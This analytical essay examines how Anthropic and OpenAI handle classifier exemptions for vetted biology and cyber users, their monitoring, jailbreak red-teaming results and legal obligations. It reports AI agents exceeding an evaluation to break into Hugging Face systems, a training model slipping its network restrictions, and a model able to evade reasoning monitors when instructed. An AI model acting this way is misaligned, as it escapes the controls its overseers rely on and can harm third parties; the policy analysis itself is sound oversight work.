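It is looser in another respect. In the invented example used earlier, slow monitoring raised one account's yearly risk to 1 in 25,000, four times the limit under equivalence. A developer could still argue that this does not significantly increase the danger to the world, and could repeat that argument for each additional laboratory unless it also added up the risks.

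The recommendation also allows for accounts without any blocking. Anthropic expects a developer to need restrictions on the model's behaviour "and/or" ways to detect and act on violations quickly. A developer could therefore rely on monitoring alone for a virologist's account if it could show that the monitoring was fast enough and hard to evade. Anthropic expects to meet the recommendation for this threshold continuously, but does not guarantee it.

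A second threshold concerns new kinds of weapons, where the likely attackers have more expertise and money. In version 3.0, from February, it covered models that could "significantly help" such groups. Since May 2026 it has covered only models that can "functionally substitute" for the rare specialists whom a well-resourced team would otherwise have to recruit. Anthropic's August Risk Report said that its models may give relevant groups significant help but do not meet the new threshold, according to The Next Web. That finding would have made it much harder to say that the models were below the February threshold.

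Vetting has to be more rigorous at this level, because the likely attackers include people with genuine credentials. Past the threshold, Anthropic plans to extend protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to more uses. It recommends that the industry make misuse unlikely even by well-funded, well-staffed groups. As long as Anthropic considers its models below the threshold, it does not have to say whether its exemptions would withstand such a group. In his review of the August report, Zvi Mowshowitz accepted the substitution of experts as a reasonable main scenario but worried about ignoring other routes.

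### What the Risk Reports cover

A Risk Report must describe the safeguards on each model it covers and discuss their effectiveness. Anthropic must then assess the remaining risk, explain why the benefits justify it and describe noteworthy changes since the last report. Exemptions fit within these topics, so Anthropic could use the reports to publish how many organisations are exempt, how its vetting performed in tests and how long it takes to detect a stolen key, but the policy does not specifically require any of these.

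In one of the 2026 reports, Anthropic lists access controls as a separate safeguard for models under ASL-3 protections, alongside classifiers and offline monitoring. According to the table of contents, the section on access controls is only a page or so long. It starts on page 69, after two other sections that start on the same page, and the next section starts on page 70. A demonstration of equivalence with error rates and test results would be hard to fit in that space, although Anthropic might keep such evidence elsewhere.

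The policy also leaves unclear whether reports must cover a model that only vetted organisations can use. Reports cover "publicly deployed" models, a term Anthropic does not define, and some models that it uses internally. A model restricted to vetted organisations is neither fully public nor internal. If Anthropic instead exempts some users from the classifiers on a public model, the report clearly has to cover that model's safeguards.

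The August 2026 report shows how useful the duty to disclose changes can be. When Anthropic adopted version 3.0, the classifiers were still off on the platforms its contractors used, so for the first weeks its promise to maintain ASL-3 protections was untrue for about 50,000 people. Anthropic disclosed the gap partly to prompt other developers to look for similar ones, and The Next Web knew of no rival that had published anything comparable about its own safeguards. Mowshowitz had been sceptical of the reports but changed his mind because Anthropic revealed alarming information that it could have kept to itself.

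However, disclosure after the event does not replace a test that a company must pass beforehand. If an exemption had weak controls, readers might learn of it up to six months later, and only if Anthropic had noticed. Outside review therefore matters more under the new policy than under the old one, but Anthropic must obtain a full external review only when a report omits important information and covers a model that has crossed the threshold for automating AI research. Exempting thousands of users from biology classifiers would not require one. The Long-Term Benefit Trust could still use the power it gained in April 2026 to have outside experts examine the section on access controls alone.

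Anthropic also promises to make a significant effort to catch up when it has strong evidence that a competitor has a markedly better safeguard that it could adopt at similar cost. This could raise the standard of vetting across companies, but a company would first have to know how well its competitor's vetting works, and neither Anthropic nor OpenAI publishes error rates.

### OpenAI's framework for regulators

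OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published on 28 May 2026, explains how the company meets its legal obligations in California and the EU. It does not replace the Preparedness Framework, which OpenAI (2026) said "remains the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks. The new document has no clause on vetted or trusted users, and it does not repeat the three claims OpenAI can use to show that its safeguards against misuse are sufficient.

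An exemption can still fit under the general rule on safeguards. OpenAI chooses safeguards "taking into account the model's release and distribution strategy". That strategy may include giving one version of a model to the public and another to a few laboratories, with different safeguards for each. If the remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels, OpenAI does not deploy the model until additional safeguards sufficiently reduce it.

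So for the virologist, OpenAI would only have to conclude that the risk without the classifier is acceptable, even if it is higher than it would be with the classifier on. OpenAI does not state how much risk is acceptable, so this rule has the same gap as the Preparedness Framework.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework concerns harm on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, while its newer legal framework covers single incidents with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. If someone used an exempt account to plan a chemical attack that killed 200 people, only the legal framework's definition would cover it. The legal framework therefore requires OpenAI to consider misuse of exempt accounts that the Preparedness Framework could leave out.

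The rule on remaining risk refers to the risks "associated with the model", whereas the Preparedness Framework refers to those of the proposed deployment. This is a weakness, because a single rating for the whole model could hide the risk posed by exempt accounts.

A requirement that OpenAI document why it considers the risk acceptable partly corrects this. The justification must include "reasonably foreseeable conditions under which the justification may no longer hold". For an exemption, obvious conditions would be that the programme had grown far beyond the group OpenAI first assessed, or that access keys had been stolen from several customers. OpenAI gives no examples for exempt users, but a regulator who read the justification could ask about any such conditions that were missing.

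### The unfinished rewrite of the Preparedness Framework

OpenAI announced the rewrite of its framework on 18 August 2026, after one of its unreleased models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Another model, Astra, had also shown signs of reaching the Critical threshold in cybersecurity. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the rewrite was in progress. No new version is known to have appeared by early October, so the April 2025 version is the latest known.

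The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* dates most of the framework to December 2023. OpenAI added the rules that matter for exemptions later, when it introduced trust-based access in April 2025. The article also reports that OpenAI dissolved its preparedness team in July and that outside organisations will take part in the revision. They could help if they can ask for evidence about vetting, but OpenAI has not said what their role will be.

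OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives some idea of where its new framework is heading. OpenAI wants to combine monitoring, alignment (making models behave as intended) and security across training and deployment. The post is mainly about models that act without permission during training and testing. It doesn't mention vetted customers or trust-based access, which leaves open whether trust will remain a sufficient safeguard against misuse.

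Exemptions for OpenAI's own staff have already become harder to justify. OpenAI's rule for Critical models, unlike its misuse rule for High models, also applies during development, even if the company does not plan to release the model. Researchers may still need versions that do not refuse requests, but the company must then control the risk another way.

OpenAI's new monitoring system is an example of such a control. Detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every token and pass suspicious cases to more powerful automated investigators. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of the system finding concerning activity. If the alert is for a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff should pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of the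 work it covers.

These are targets for internal work, not measurements of how fast OpenAI catches a dishonest customer, but they show what a developer could specify for exempt accounts. The hypothetical thief who used a laboratory's key for nine days would have had far less time to collect answers under a one-hour limit, if the detectors could tell his questions from the virologist's.

### California: keeping to the published text

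California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53), signed in September 2025, requires large AI developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and to comply with it. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation. A company can change its framework, but it must publish the new version and its reasons for the change. The law makes promises that had been voluntary partly enforceable, but it leaves much of their content to the company.

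The relevant document for OpenAI is its Frontier Governance Framework. Exempting a group from classifiers does not by itself breach the framework, because OpenAI does not promise there that every request will pass through one. OpenAI would breach it by exempting a group without assessing the remaining risk, or by going ahead after finding that risk unacceptable. A prosecutor would find it much easier to prove that OpenAI skipped the assessment than that it misjudged what risk is acceptable.

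Anthropic's position is different because it addresses the California law and similar rules in a Frontier Compliance Framework, separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy. Removing the equivalence test from the policy therefore does not settle what the company must do under California law, and a breach of the policy is not automatically a breach of the law.

The Act also bars a developer from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from its models or about how it manages that risk. This ban extends beyond the legal framework, so it could cover a safeguards report, a Risk Report or a launch announcement. It exempts statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances.

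If a developer exempts 40 laboratories but announces that every biology question goes through its classifier, the announcement is false. Whether the error is material might depend on the number of laboratories. If the developer instead announces that its protections include classifiers and access controls for exempt users, as Anthropic's policy now does, the statement is accurate. It is harder to judge a company that says only that its "required safeguards are in place" and mentions the exemptions in a long technical report. The answer would depend largely on whether the framework permitted exemptions and whether the company had evidence that its other controls worked.

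The good-faith exception would matter for a failure like Anthropic's contractor gap. The company rated the risk as "very low" in February 2026 without knowing that the classifiers were off on those platforms. That ignorance would support a claim of good faith, but a court could still ask whether failing to check was reasonable. Anthropic corrected its claim in August, after the gap was discovered. A company that repeated the old claim after such a discovery would have a much weaker defence.

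### The EU: vetted access as a safeguard

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the AI Act. Under its safety chapter, developers should choose safeguards that take into account a model's release and distribution strategy, and OpenAI's framework uses almost the same wording. The Code's examples of safeguards include staged access, such as limiting a model to vetted users at first and widening access as monitoring results come in.

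This supports releasing a new model only to vetted laboratories, since fewer people can then misuse it. It is weaker support for a classifier exemption on a model that the public already uses, because vetting does not reduce the number of users there. The exemption removes a safeguard for some of them, and the developer still has to show that the remaining risk is acceptable. The Code also lists filtering of requests and answers as an example, but does not require it for every user.

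OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the Code in 2025. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta declined to sign. The AI Act still applies to all five companies when they offer such models in the EU. The Code gives its signatories a shared starting point on vetted access, even where their own frameworks differ.

Signatories also send the EU's AI Office reports on their models. This could partly make up for the evidence being confidential, because officials can ask how a developer vets exempt users without making the checks public. But the officials would be judging whether the risk is acceptable, and a developer could satisfy them without comparing an exempt account with an ordinary one.

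A gradual increase in exemptions may not lead to an update under OpenAI's rules for these reports. The company promises an update if it has reasonable grounds to believe that its case for accepting the risk has been "materially undermined", for instance because the way people use a model has become more dangerous. It also considers every six months whether the reports on its most capable models need updating, but it will not consider an update necessary then if the model's capabilities have not materially changed. If a programme grew from ten exempt laboratories to a thousand while the model stayed the same, the six-monthly check would not by itself require an update.

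## 2026: less restricted cyber and biology models for vetted users

In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI greatly expanded less restricted access to their models, mainly for computer security. In its 2025 system cards, OpenAI had treated special access for biologists as a small remaining risk. Its 2026 system cards for GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-6 Astra instead list trust-based access among the safeguards. In September, OpenAI released a model that exceeded its Critical threshold, and its case for the release depended partly on who could use the model's strongest abilities.

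### February: GPT-5.3-Codex and Trusted Access for Cyber

GPT-5.3-Codex, a model that writes and runs code, was the first launch that OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity. A model at this level removes existing bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for example by automating a whole operation against a reasonably well-defended target. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the model passed the company's minimum scores on three sets of tests and solved 12 of 15 simulated network attacks at least once. OpenAI treated the model as High because the company could not rule out that it had reached that level. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, sounded more certain, calling it the first model that "hits 'high'" in cybersecurity (Fortune, 2026).

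OpenAI sorts sensitive security requests into three groups. Low-risk dual-use requests are mostly educational or routine. High-risk dual-use requests involve complex exploitation, automated searches for vulnerabilities or large-scale scanning, without stealing data or damaging anything. The third group is harmful actions, which include stealing passwords or running malware on someone else's systems.

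Trusted Access for Cyber, which OpenAI launched with the model, gives businesses and individuals with a legitimate need access to help with high-risk dual-use work, such as penetration testing (authorised attacks on a client's systems), finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, and taking malware apart to see how it works. OpenAI still prohibits members from stealing data, creating malware or testing systems without authorisation (*Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber*, 2026). Security teams that need more permissive models can ask to join a separate, invitation-only programme.

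At first, anyone who logged in had the model's advanced security abilities by default, and OpenAI required identity checks only from people who frequently used the high-risk dual-use functions. For everyone else, trust-based access required little more than an account that OpenAI could monitor and close.

Suppose a hospital hires a penetration tester to break into its network. She could start with an ordinary account. According to OpenAI's *Cyber Safety*, if the company's detection systems flagged her requests, it might send them to GPT-5.2, an older model. She could then verify her identity, join the programme and continue with the stronger model.

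OpenAI continued to monitor members. It adapted the two-stage biology monitor from ChatGPT agent so that the monitor's reasoning model assigned security content to one of the three groups. OpenAI also tracked flagged activity on each account, sent some cases to human experts and could expel members who often asked for harmful actions.

On deliberately difficult examples, the monitor's reasoning model caught 88.8% of the answers it should have flagged, but only 24.1% of its flags were correct. Red-teamers who spent 1,375 hours looking for universal jailbreaks found six. In a separate exercise, testers found 132 cases that the monitor should have blocked but did not. OpenAI decided that the jailbreaks did not need to delay the launch, because it had other safeguards and would fix the gaps.

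The UK AI Security Institute built a universal jailbreak in about ten hours. The jailbreak got prohibited help on roughly 78% of the requests in a test set, with up to 200 attempts per request. Less skilled testers in OpenAI's own exercise spent longer and reported no universal jailbreaks.

A skilled attacker who can defeat the monitor in ten hours gains little by joining the programme under false pretences. An exemption therefore gives up protection mainly against unskilled attackers who could never defeat the monitor, so vetting has to be especially good at keeping them out.

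Monitoring is also harder inside the programme, because honest penetration testers routinely ask for exploits. Suppose, hypothetically, that one of 1,000 members is malicious, and that the monitor flags 90% of malicious members and 20% of honest ones. It would flag about 200 honest members and probably the malicious one, and staff would have to tell them apart. OpenAI acknowledges this "needle-in-a-haystack" problem in the system card.

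OpenAI lists trust-based access as the last of four safeguards, after safety training, monitoring and account enforcement. It concludes that the risk is sufficiently minimised and gives three main reasons: jailbreaks are hard to find, monitors can catch the people who use them, and the company can quickly fix those that become public. Of these, only the monitoring helps against someone who joins the programme dishonestly.

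The system card therefore also lists "bad actors gaining trusted access" as a remaining risk. OpenAI expects its vetting to create significant obstacles for such people, much as Anthropic had argued in May 2025. It accepts that some may get through and that the outside company that verifies identities could make mistakes. The system card reports tests of the safety training and the monitor, but not of the vetting.

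### April to June: Anthropic releases one model with two sets of safeguards

In April, Anthropic made Claude Mythos Preview available only to vetted organisations. In June it released a single model under two names. Claude Fable 5, the public version, has classifiers that block or divert dangerous requests. Claude Mythos 5 is for vetted organisations and has fewer restrictions. Anthropic used the same arrangement for the 5.1 successors to both.

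Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share the same underlying model, so a test result that places Fable 5 past a capability threshold also applies to Mythos 5. Anthropic can rely heavily on tests of the classifiers for Fable 5, but for Mythos 5 it depends more on vetting, account security and monitoring.

Using two names also makes claims about safeguards easier to check. If Anthropic announces that Fable 5 has biology classifiers, that can be true for every user, as long as Anthropic grants no exemptions on Fable 5 itself.

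But giving a model a separate name does not prevent unauthorized access. The contractors who stole a key from one of Anthropic's platforms used it to access Mythos Preview with no blocking biology classifiers.

Paired versions would also make equivalent assurance easier to test, because a red team could put the same harmful requests to both and measure how much more help it got from Mythos 5. But Anthropic's policy stopped requiring such a comparison in February.

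### July: harm that no user intended

Trust-based access addresses the risk that someone will misuse a model, but in July 2026 OpenAI's models caused harm without anyone misusing them. OpenAI was running ExploitGym, an internal evaluation that tests whether AI agents (models that use software tools to carry out long tasks) can exploit known flaws in programs. The agents went beyond the test and compromised systems at Hugging Face. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) also reports that this happened during internal testing. The incident did not involve a customer or a classifier exemption.

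The incident is still relevant to exemptions because OpenAI was running the models with reduced safeguards. *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that OpenAI later repeated the conditions with its ordinary product safeguards and concluded that these would have prevented the attack. The company did not specify which safeguard would have worked. A classifier that blocks exploit development is a plausible candidate, and developers relax this kind of safeguard for security professionals.

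Even if the hospital's penetration tester has trusted access and is entirely honest, the agent she runs could attack the hospital's network through a supplier that never agreed to a test, if that were the easiest way in. Checking her identity and honesty would not prevent this. Vetting could help indirectly if OpenAI admitted only organisations that isolate their test systems and supervise their agents closely.

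The incident does not show how often exempt customers' agents would cause harm. OpenAI had told its agents to develop exploits and given them very hard tasks, while most exempt customers keep some blocking and monitoring.

OpenAI had identified part of the problem in February, when it wrote in the GPT-5.3-Codex system card that its framework might seem to require safeguards for any internal use of a model rated High in cybersecurity. It had meant to require them only if the model could also work autonomously for long periods, but said it lacked robust tests for that ability. It already monitored internal use of its coding models, but only after the fact, and said this would not be adequate for a safeguards report on internal deployment.

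### August: GPT-5.6-Cyber and Daybreak

Two weeks after releasing GPT-5.5, OpenAI offered GPT-5.5-Cyber in a limited preview to people who defend critical infrastructure. GPT-5.6-Cyber followed in August. OpenAI now also calls Trusted Access for Cyber "Daybreak access". One form of it, Daybreak Blue, gives defenders OpenAI's general models with fewer blocks on security work.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published in September, shows how much Daybreak Blue changes. OpenAI gave two general models, GPT-5.6 Sol and the newer Astra, the same tasks with and without this access and recorded how many they completed:

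| Task | Sol, ordinary access | Sol, Daybreak Blue | Astra, ordinary access | Astra, Daybreak Blue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing a proof-of-concept exploit | 5% | 90% | 2.4% | 92% |
| Security red-teaming | 8% | 66% | 7.4% | 76.9% |

A proof-of-concept exploit is code that shows an attacker could use a flaw. Defenders need these exploits to decide which flaws to fix first, and criminals can adapt them for attacks. With Daybreak Blue, both models also completed every task that involved finding, analysing and patching vulnerabilities.

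Daybreak Blue is only a partial exemption. In a separate test with a wider range of security requests, Astra fully completed 3.5% of them with this access. OpenAI says this low figure is consistent with its aim of blocking activity outside the programme's intended scope. The test counts only complete answers, so Astra may have partly helped with some of the other requests.

A narrower exemption gives a dishonest member less to gain. But exploit writing is among the most dangerous dual-use activities, and its completion rate rose more than that of red-teaming. The argument for Daybreak Blue therefore depends heavily on who gets access and how well OpenAI monitors them.

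### The duty to halt development at Critical

Astra was the first model that OpenAI designated as Critical in cybersecurity. A model qualifies as Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a general goal.

The April 2025 framework requires safeguards at this level even during development, and OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified them.

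On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra was Critical. It introduced isolated test environments, restrictions on network and tool access, stronger protection for the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), and monitoring whenever Astra acted as an agent. It paused any Astra work that did not yet meet the new requirements. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) described this as slowing development until the right safeguards were in place. On 18 August, OpenAI was still moving many paused workloads to more secure systems and was giving priority to safety research.

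The pause was only partial, so whether OpenAI followed its own rule depends on when the duty to halt began. On a literal reading, the duty began only on 1 September, when OpenAI formally designated Astra as Critical. OpenAI had already specified the safeguards by then.

On a more cautious reading, the duty began on 7 August. OpenAI had treated earlier models as High when it could not rule that level out, and the same approach would make Astra Critical from that date. OpenAI could then continue only if the controls it announced that day counted as suitable safeguards. It was fairly specific about how it would secure its own systems and monitor the model, but it mentioned only more testing of its safeguards against misuse by customers. Those controls could be enough for work inside the company, where customers had no access, but not for a release.

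### What OpenAI specified for Astra

In *Path to Astra*, OpenAI set two requirements for its safeguards. First, they must "robustly prevent malicious actors" from using the model to exploit unknown flaws in well-defended critical systems or to carry out complete attacks on such targets. Second, they must quickly detect and contain harmful actions that the model takes on its own. The second requirement also covers use inside OpenAI and responds to the kind of failure that occurred in July.

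OpenAI uses several safeguards to meet these requirements:

- It trained Astra to refuse more attacks. The model refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for Sol.
- Classifiers check requests and answers. Some read the model's internal activity and pause an answer while another system decides whether it is harmful.
- On accounts that OpenAI considers higher risk, Astra refuses most dual-use security requests that it would normally answer.
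- A separate monitor examines the model's reasoning and actions, and can stop a task when the model seems to be acting without authorisation.
- OpenAI restricts advanced security work to trusted users.

The two requirements specify the harm that safeguards must prevent, but not how reliably they must prevent it. *Path to Astra* gives the refusal rate but no minimum acceptable rate. In the same post, OpenAI concluded that the safeguards minimised the risk enough for release. Outsiders therefore learned the full set of requirements on the same day that they learned of OpenAI's judgement that it had met them.

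OpenAI tested the second requirement with a version of the July evaluation. This version used the hardest ExploitGym tasks, and a model could attack decoy targets in the surrounding system instead of doing its assigned work. Without product safeguards, Sol tried to reach these targets in 56% of tests, while Astra never did. OpenAI later added a caution to the system card that the absence of observed failures does not show that Astra will behave reliably in other settings.

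### How limited access fits the claim that Astra is safe to release

OpenAI began releasing Astra on 3 September to a limited set of Daybreak organisations. ChatGPT subscribers and software developers were to follow within days, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). The first organisations received the model early, but with the full product safeguards on. OpenAI limited advanced security work to a small group of alpha testers and planned to allow it more widely through Daybreak Blue.

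OpenAI's first requirement allows this arrangement because the safeguards only have to stop "malicious actors" from developing dangerous exploits. If they had to stop everyone, giving the alpha testers access would violate the requirement, because OpenAI wants them to do that work. Under the April 2025 framework, OpenAI can therefore rely on refusals and classifiers for the public, and on trust and monitoring for the testers.

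In the system card, OpenAI describes its trusted access programmes as a way to "reserve the most sensitive cybersecurity and biological capabilities for trusted users". The programmes lower the risk from public use by adding a restriction, but they also remove protections that Astra would otherwise have when alpha testers use it, so OpenAI needs evidence that these testers and their accounts are safe.

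The system card's threat model is more explicit about this danger than OpenAI's 2025 discussion of special access. It includes stolen trusted accounts, use beyond the approved purpose, and attackers who combine individually permitted steps across several sessions or accounts. The worst outcomes in it are a self-spreading attack on widely used software, disruption of critical infrastructure, and a breach of international financial systems that causes billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI assumes that some attackers have substantial resources. Such attackers might be able to place an employee in a trusted security firm, which an identity check would not reveal.

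### Why detection has to be faster for Astra

OpenAI's tests show how quickly someone with full access could benefit. Its experts asked Astra to attack a widely used browser and supervised the work without offering ideas. After 29 hours, the model had found previously unknown flaws and combined them into a working attack. The experts then found that the test version lacked some of the browser's usual protections, so they asked Astra to adapt the attack to the official release, which took another 12 hours. A similar attack on the core of an operating system took no more than 12 hours in total.

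Irregular, an outside security company, found that Astra solved 86 of 226 difficult challenges, compared with 34 for Sol. It saw no successful attacks by Astra on fully hardened targets.

In the earlier hypothetical case, a thief used a biology laboratory's key for nine days before Anthropic noticed. If he had instead stolen an alpha tester's account and worked at the pace of OpenAI's browser test, he could have finished a browser attack in 41 hours and had a week left to use it. The developer may therefore have to detect misuse of an exempt cyber account within hours. It may have longer in biology, where an attacker would probably need repeated help.

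OpenAI reports extensive testing for jailbreaks. One part of its automated red-teaming used an estimated 200,000 hours of AI chip time, counting only the computing for the model under attack. The red-teaming found new jailbreaks that got the model to help with exploits, and OpenAI added protections against them. Four private companies also tried to break the safeguards, and none found a jailbreak severe enough to meet OpenAI's criteria. These results support the claim that ordinary accounts are well protected, but they don't measure how well OpenAI selects its alpha testers or how soon it would notice a stolen account.

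Monitoring has to cover part of that gap, but the new monitor for unauthorised actions runs alongside the agent, so harm can occur before it intervenes. In one type of software connection, requests have no lasting identifier, so the monitor can send alerts but cannot link the requests into a complete task or pause the work automatically.

Astra is also harder to monitor than Sol. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra has more control over what it writes in its visible reasoning and can sometimes evade monitors when testers instruct it to. OpenAI found this mainly in tests designed to elicit it, and considers Astra less likely than Sol to break safety rules overall. But a malicious trusted user could give Astra the same instruction, so OpenAI should not rely on the model's reasoning alone to catch such a user.

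### Biology access on the same model

Astra has a separate programme for life scientists, Trusted Access for Biology Research, which is open only to vetted organisations. It relaxes restrictions on OpenAI's general models.

On an ordinary account, Astra's monitor restricts help with tasks such as troubleshooting an experiment on a respiratory virus or improving a method for growing a toxin. An approved laboratory such as the virologist's can get detailed help with legitimate work of this kind, but its use is still monitored and the most dangerous requests remain blocked. OpenAI had planned the same arrangement for its 2025 programme.

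Stricter safeguards for the public may give honest researchers more reason to apply for an exemption, because they can also block harmless requests. In an outside test by SecureBio, Astra with its safeguards on refused 82.9% of the requests it should refuse, up from 66.2% for Sol. But it answered 95.3% of harmless requests, down from 99% for Sol.

The risk argument for biology also differs from the one for cybersecurity. Astra scored below OpenAI's provisional thresholds for the Critical level in biology. When OpenAI released the model, it was still preparing safeguards for that level, including through a workshop with 25 scientific and biosecurity leaders. At the Critical level, the likely attackers include experts, who might already work in an approved laboratory, so OpenAI would need stronger evidence about individuals and their projects than institutional vetting alone can provide.

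### November: safeguards from training to release

On 18 November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* set out the company's wider approach, which combines four kinds of protection: aligning the model, keeping it in an isolated environment, blocking harmful behaviour and monitoring. The approach covers research, internal use and release to customers. For customer releases, OpenAI aims to protect against both misuse and harmful actions by the model itself, so an exempt security firm's use of the model has to be safe in both respects.

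Trusted customers face less blocking and may run agents outside OpenAI's isolated research systems, so preventing harm depends more on alignment and monitoring. Limiting this access to trusted users can reduce the risk of deliberate misuse, but it cannot replace alignment or monitoring if an agent exceeds its instructions.

*OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, an article on the Chinese technology site IT之家 (IT Home), reports that OpenAI took the Hugging Face incident as proof that isolation alone cannot contain a highly capable model. OpenAI now uses safety cases that require stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training. These address the danger that a model will act without authorisation, but they would not show whether a customer who asks for less restricted access is honest.

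In a second failure on 20 September, after Astra's release, a research model in training used a configuration error to get around its network restrictions and gain limited internet access. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days. Like the July incident, this happened inside the company and involved no exempt customer.

OpenAI has since built a "Control Room" that can stop further output from a research model within 35 seconds of an order to do so. That figure excludes the time needed to notice the problem. For an exempt account, the time from the first sign of misuse to the loss of access would be a more useful figure.

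## Whether frameworks limit the number of exempt users

Anthropic and OpenAI set no maximum number of exempt users in their main safety frameworks. Anthropic's 2025 policy, which required equivalent assurance, had no maximum either. Both companies promise reviews that could restrain the growth of an exemption programme, but new models and new kinds of access trigger these reviews more clearly than an increase in users does.

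### What the current texts limit

| Framework | Numerical cap | Qualitative limits | Total risk across exempt users | Publication of the count | Events that force a new review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's policy, version 3.4 (July 2026) | None | Users must be "trusted" | Part of the overall risk assessment, with no separate total | Not required | A Risk Report falls due every three to six months; a significantly more capable model |
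| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (April 2025) | None | Users must not be likely to cause severe harm; access may widen in steps | Part of the remaining risk of a deployment, with no separate total | Not required | A significant change in deployment conditions; evidence that safeguards are failing |
| OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework (May 2026) | None | None specific to exempt users | Part of the remaining risk of a model, with no separate total | Not required | Use that materially increases risk; a serious incident; a six-monthly check |

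A cap could still exist elsewhere, such as in Anthropic's Frontier Compliance Framework or in the frameworks of other developers, including Google DeepMind.

The qualitative limits restrict who can have an exemption but don't cap the number of exempt users. Anthropic's current policy does not define a trusted user. According to its more specific May 2025 safeguards report, Anthropic granted exemptions where "legitimate business needs require this" and vetted the users by hand. Every laboratory that grows viruses for vaccines might have such a need. Anthropic's non-binding plan from October 2024 suggested that exemptions would be rarer. General access would use the standard safeguards, and the company would adjust them "in certain cases, such as safety testing".

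Manual vetting limits how fast a programme can grow. If each check took two days of staff time, five full-time reviewers could approve about 600 organisations a year. But Anthropic could hire more reviewers or automate the checks, and it has not committed to manual vetting in its current policy.

OpenAI's suggestions for safeguarding trust-based access are based on the assumption that programmes will grow. Widening access in steps affects how fast a programme grows but does not cap the number of users, and rate limits restrict only how much help each user can get in a given time.

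Both companies have to assess the risk that remains after safeguards, and a complete assessment would include every exempt account. Neither has to report separately how much of that risk comes from exempt accounts, so readers who learn that the remaining risk is low cannot tell whether these accounts contribute 1% or 50% of it.

### Whether gradual growth would trigger a review

In its 2025 safeguards report, Anthropic promised a review before it deploys a novel model, puts an existing one on a new product, or offers a "significantly new form of access" that could leave its safeguards harder to enforce, such as fine-tuning. In that review, the Responsible Scaling Officer would reconsider the main assumptions behind the safety case, including whether access controls were sufficient.

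The first classifier exemption could reasonably count as a new form of access, but later exemptions that give other laboratories the same access would not. It is also uncertain whether this review still binds Anthropic, because the current policy does not list which promises in older documents still apply.

Under the current policy, Anthropic must publish an analysis between Risk Reports when it publicly deploys a model significantly more capable than those whose risks it has already analysed. It must do the same for some internal models that pose much greater risks from misalignment or automated research. Giving more people access to an existing model triggers neither requirement.

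The Responsible Scaling Officer also reviews major contracts. Anthropic's 2025 policy defined these as "i.e., deployment partnerships", but the current text uses "e.g.", so other kinds of contract may now qualify. A single agreement to exempt a national network of laboratories could count as major, but a hundred separate agreements with small laboratories probably would not, even if they added more risk in total.

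The regular Risk Reports are more likely to reveal gradual growth, because Anthropic must describe noteworthy changes in its safeguards since the previous report. But a programme that grew by 20% every three months would more than quadruple in two years, even though the change since the previous report might never be noteworthy. Comparing the programme with its size at the last full assessment would show the growth.

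OpenAI's framework requires a reassessment after a change in deployment conditions only if the internal safeguards report no longer reasonably applies. Whether adding exempt users requires one therefore depends on the reasoning in the report. If the risk was judged low because about 20 institutions had access, growth to a thousand would undermine that reasoning. If it was judged low only because OpenAI vets every institution, the reasoning would seem to apply to any number of them. In doubtful cases, OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group decides whether the framework requires an assessment.

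When OpenAI launches a new model, it could check how much a trusted access programme has grown. However, the company expects to reuse many safeguards from earlier deployments and to need few new tests for most launches. This approach is reasonable for a classifier that works the same way on the old and new models, but riskier for a trusted access programme, which may have grown much larger since OpenAI first assessed it.

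OpenAI also promises to review its safeguards if it finds reasonable evidence that they are not working as expected. An increase in the number of exempt customers would not be such evidence by itself, though misuse by one of them would. Under its newer legal framework, OpenAI may run lighter tests of a model when it has reason to believe that the model's risks have materially changed. Those tests measure the model, so they would not detect the effect of exempting more customers.

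OpenAI could solve the problem within its existing rules by including a number of exempt institutions, such as 100, among the conditions under which its reasons for accepting a risk may no longer hold. It would then have to reconsider those reasons before, or soon after, exceeding that number.

The rewrite of the Preparedness Framework is another opportunity to limit the number of exempt users. OpenAI wrote in the 2025 version that it expected to update the framework again before any of its models reached the Critical level, but no update is known to have preceded Astra's designation.

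### How risk adds up across accounts

The effect of growth can be large even when each account is fairly safe. Suppose, as in the invented example used earlier, that accounts are independent and that q, the yearly chance of a malicious user gaining use of any one of them, is 0.1%. The chance of at least one case in a year is then 9.5% with 100 accounts and 63% with 1,000. To keep the chance below a chosen limit r, the number of accounts n must satisfy

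n < ln(1 − r) / ln(1 − q)

With r at 5%, the right-hand side is about 51.3, so the developer could exempt 51 accounts.

This is the chance that a malicious user gets in, which is much higher than the chance of a catastrophe. Not all of it is added risk, because a malicious person might otherwise have used an ordinary account at the same laboratory. The number of accounts allowed also depends heavily on q. The same 5% limit would allow only five accounts if q were 1%, but 512 if q were 0.01%. A developer that does not know how often its vetting fails therefore cannot derive a sensible cap from this formula.

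**Accounts that differ.** When each account has its own chance q₁, q₂ and so on, the chance P of at least one case is

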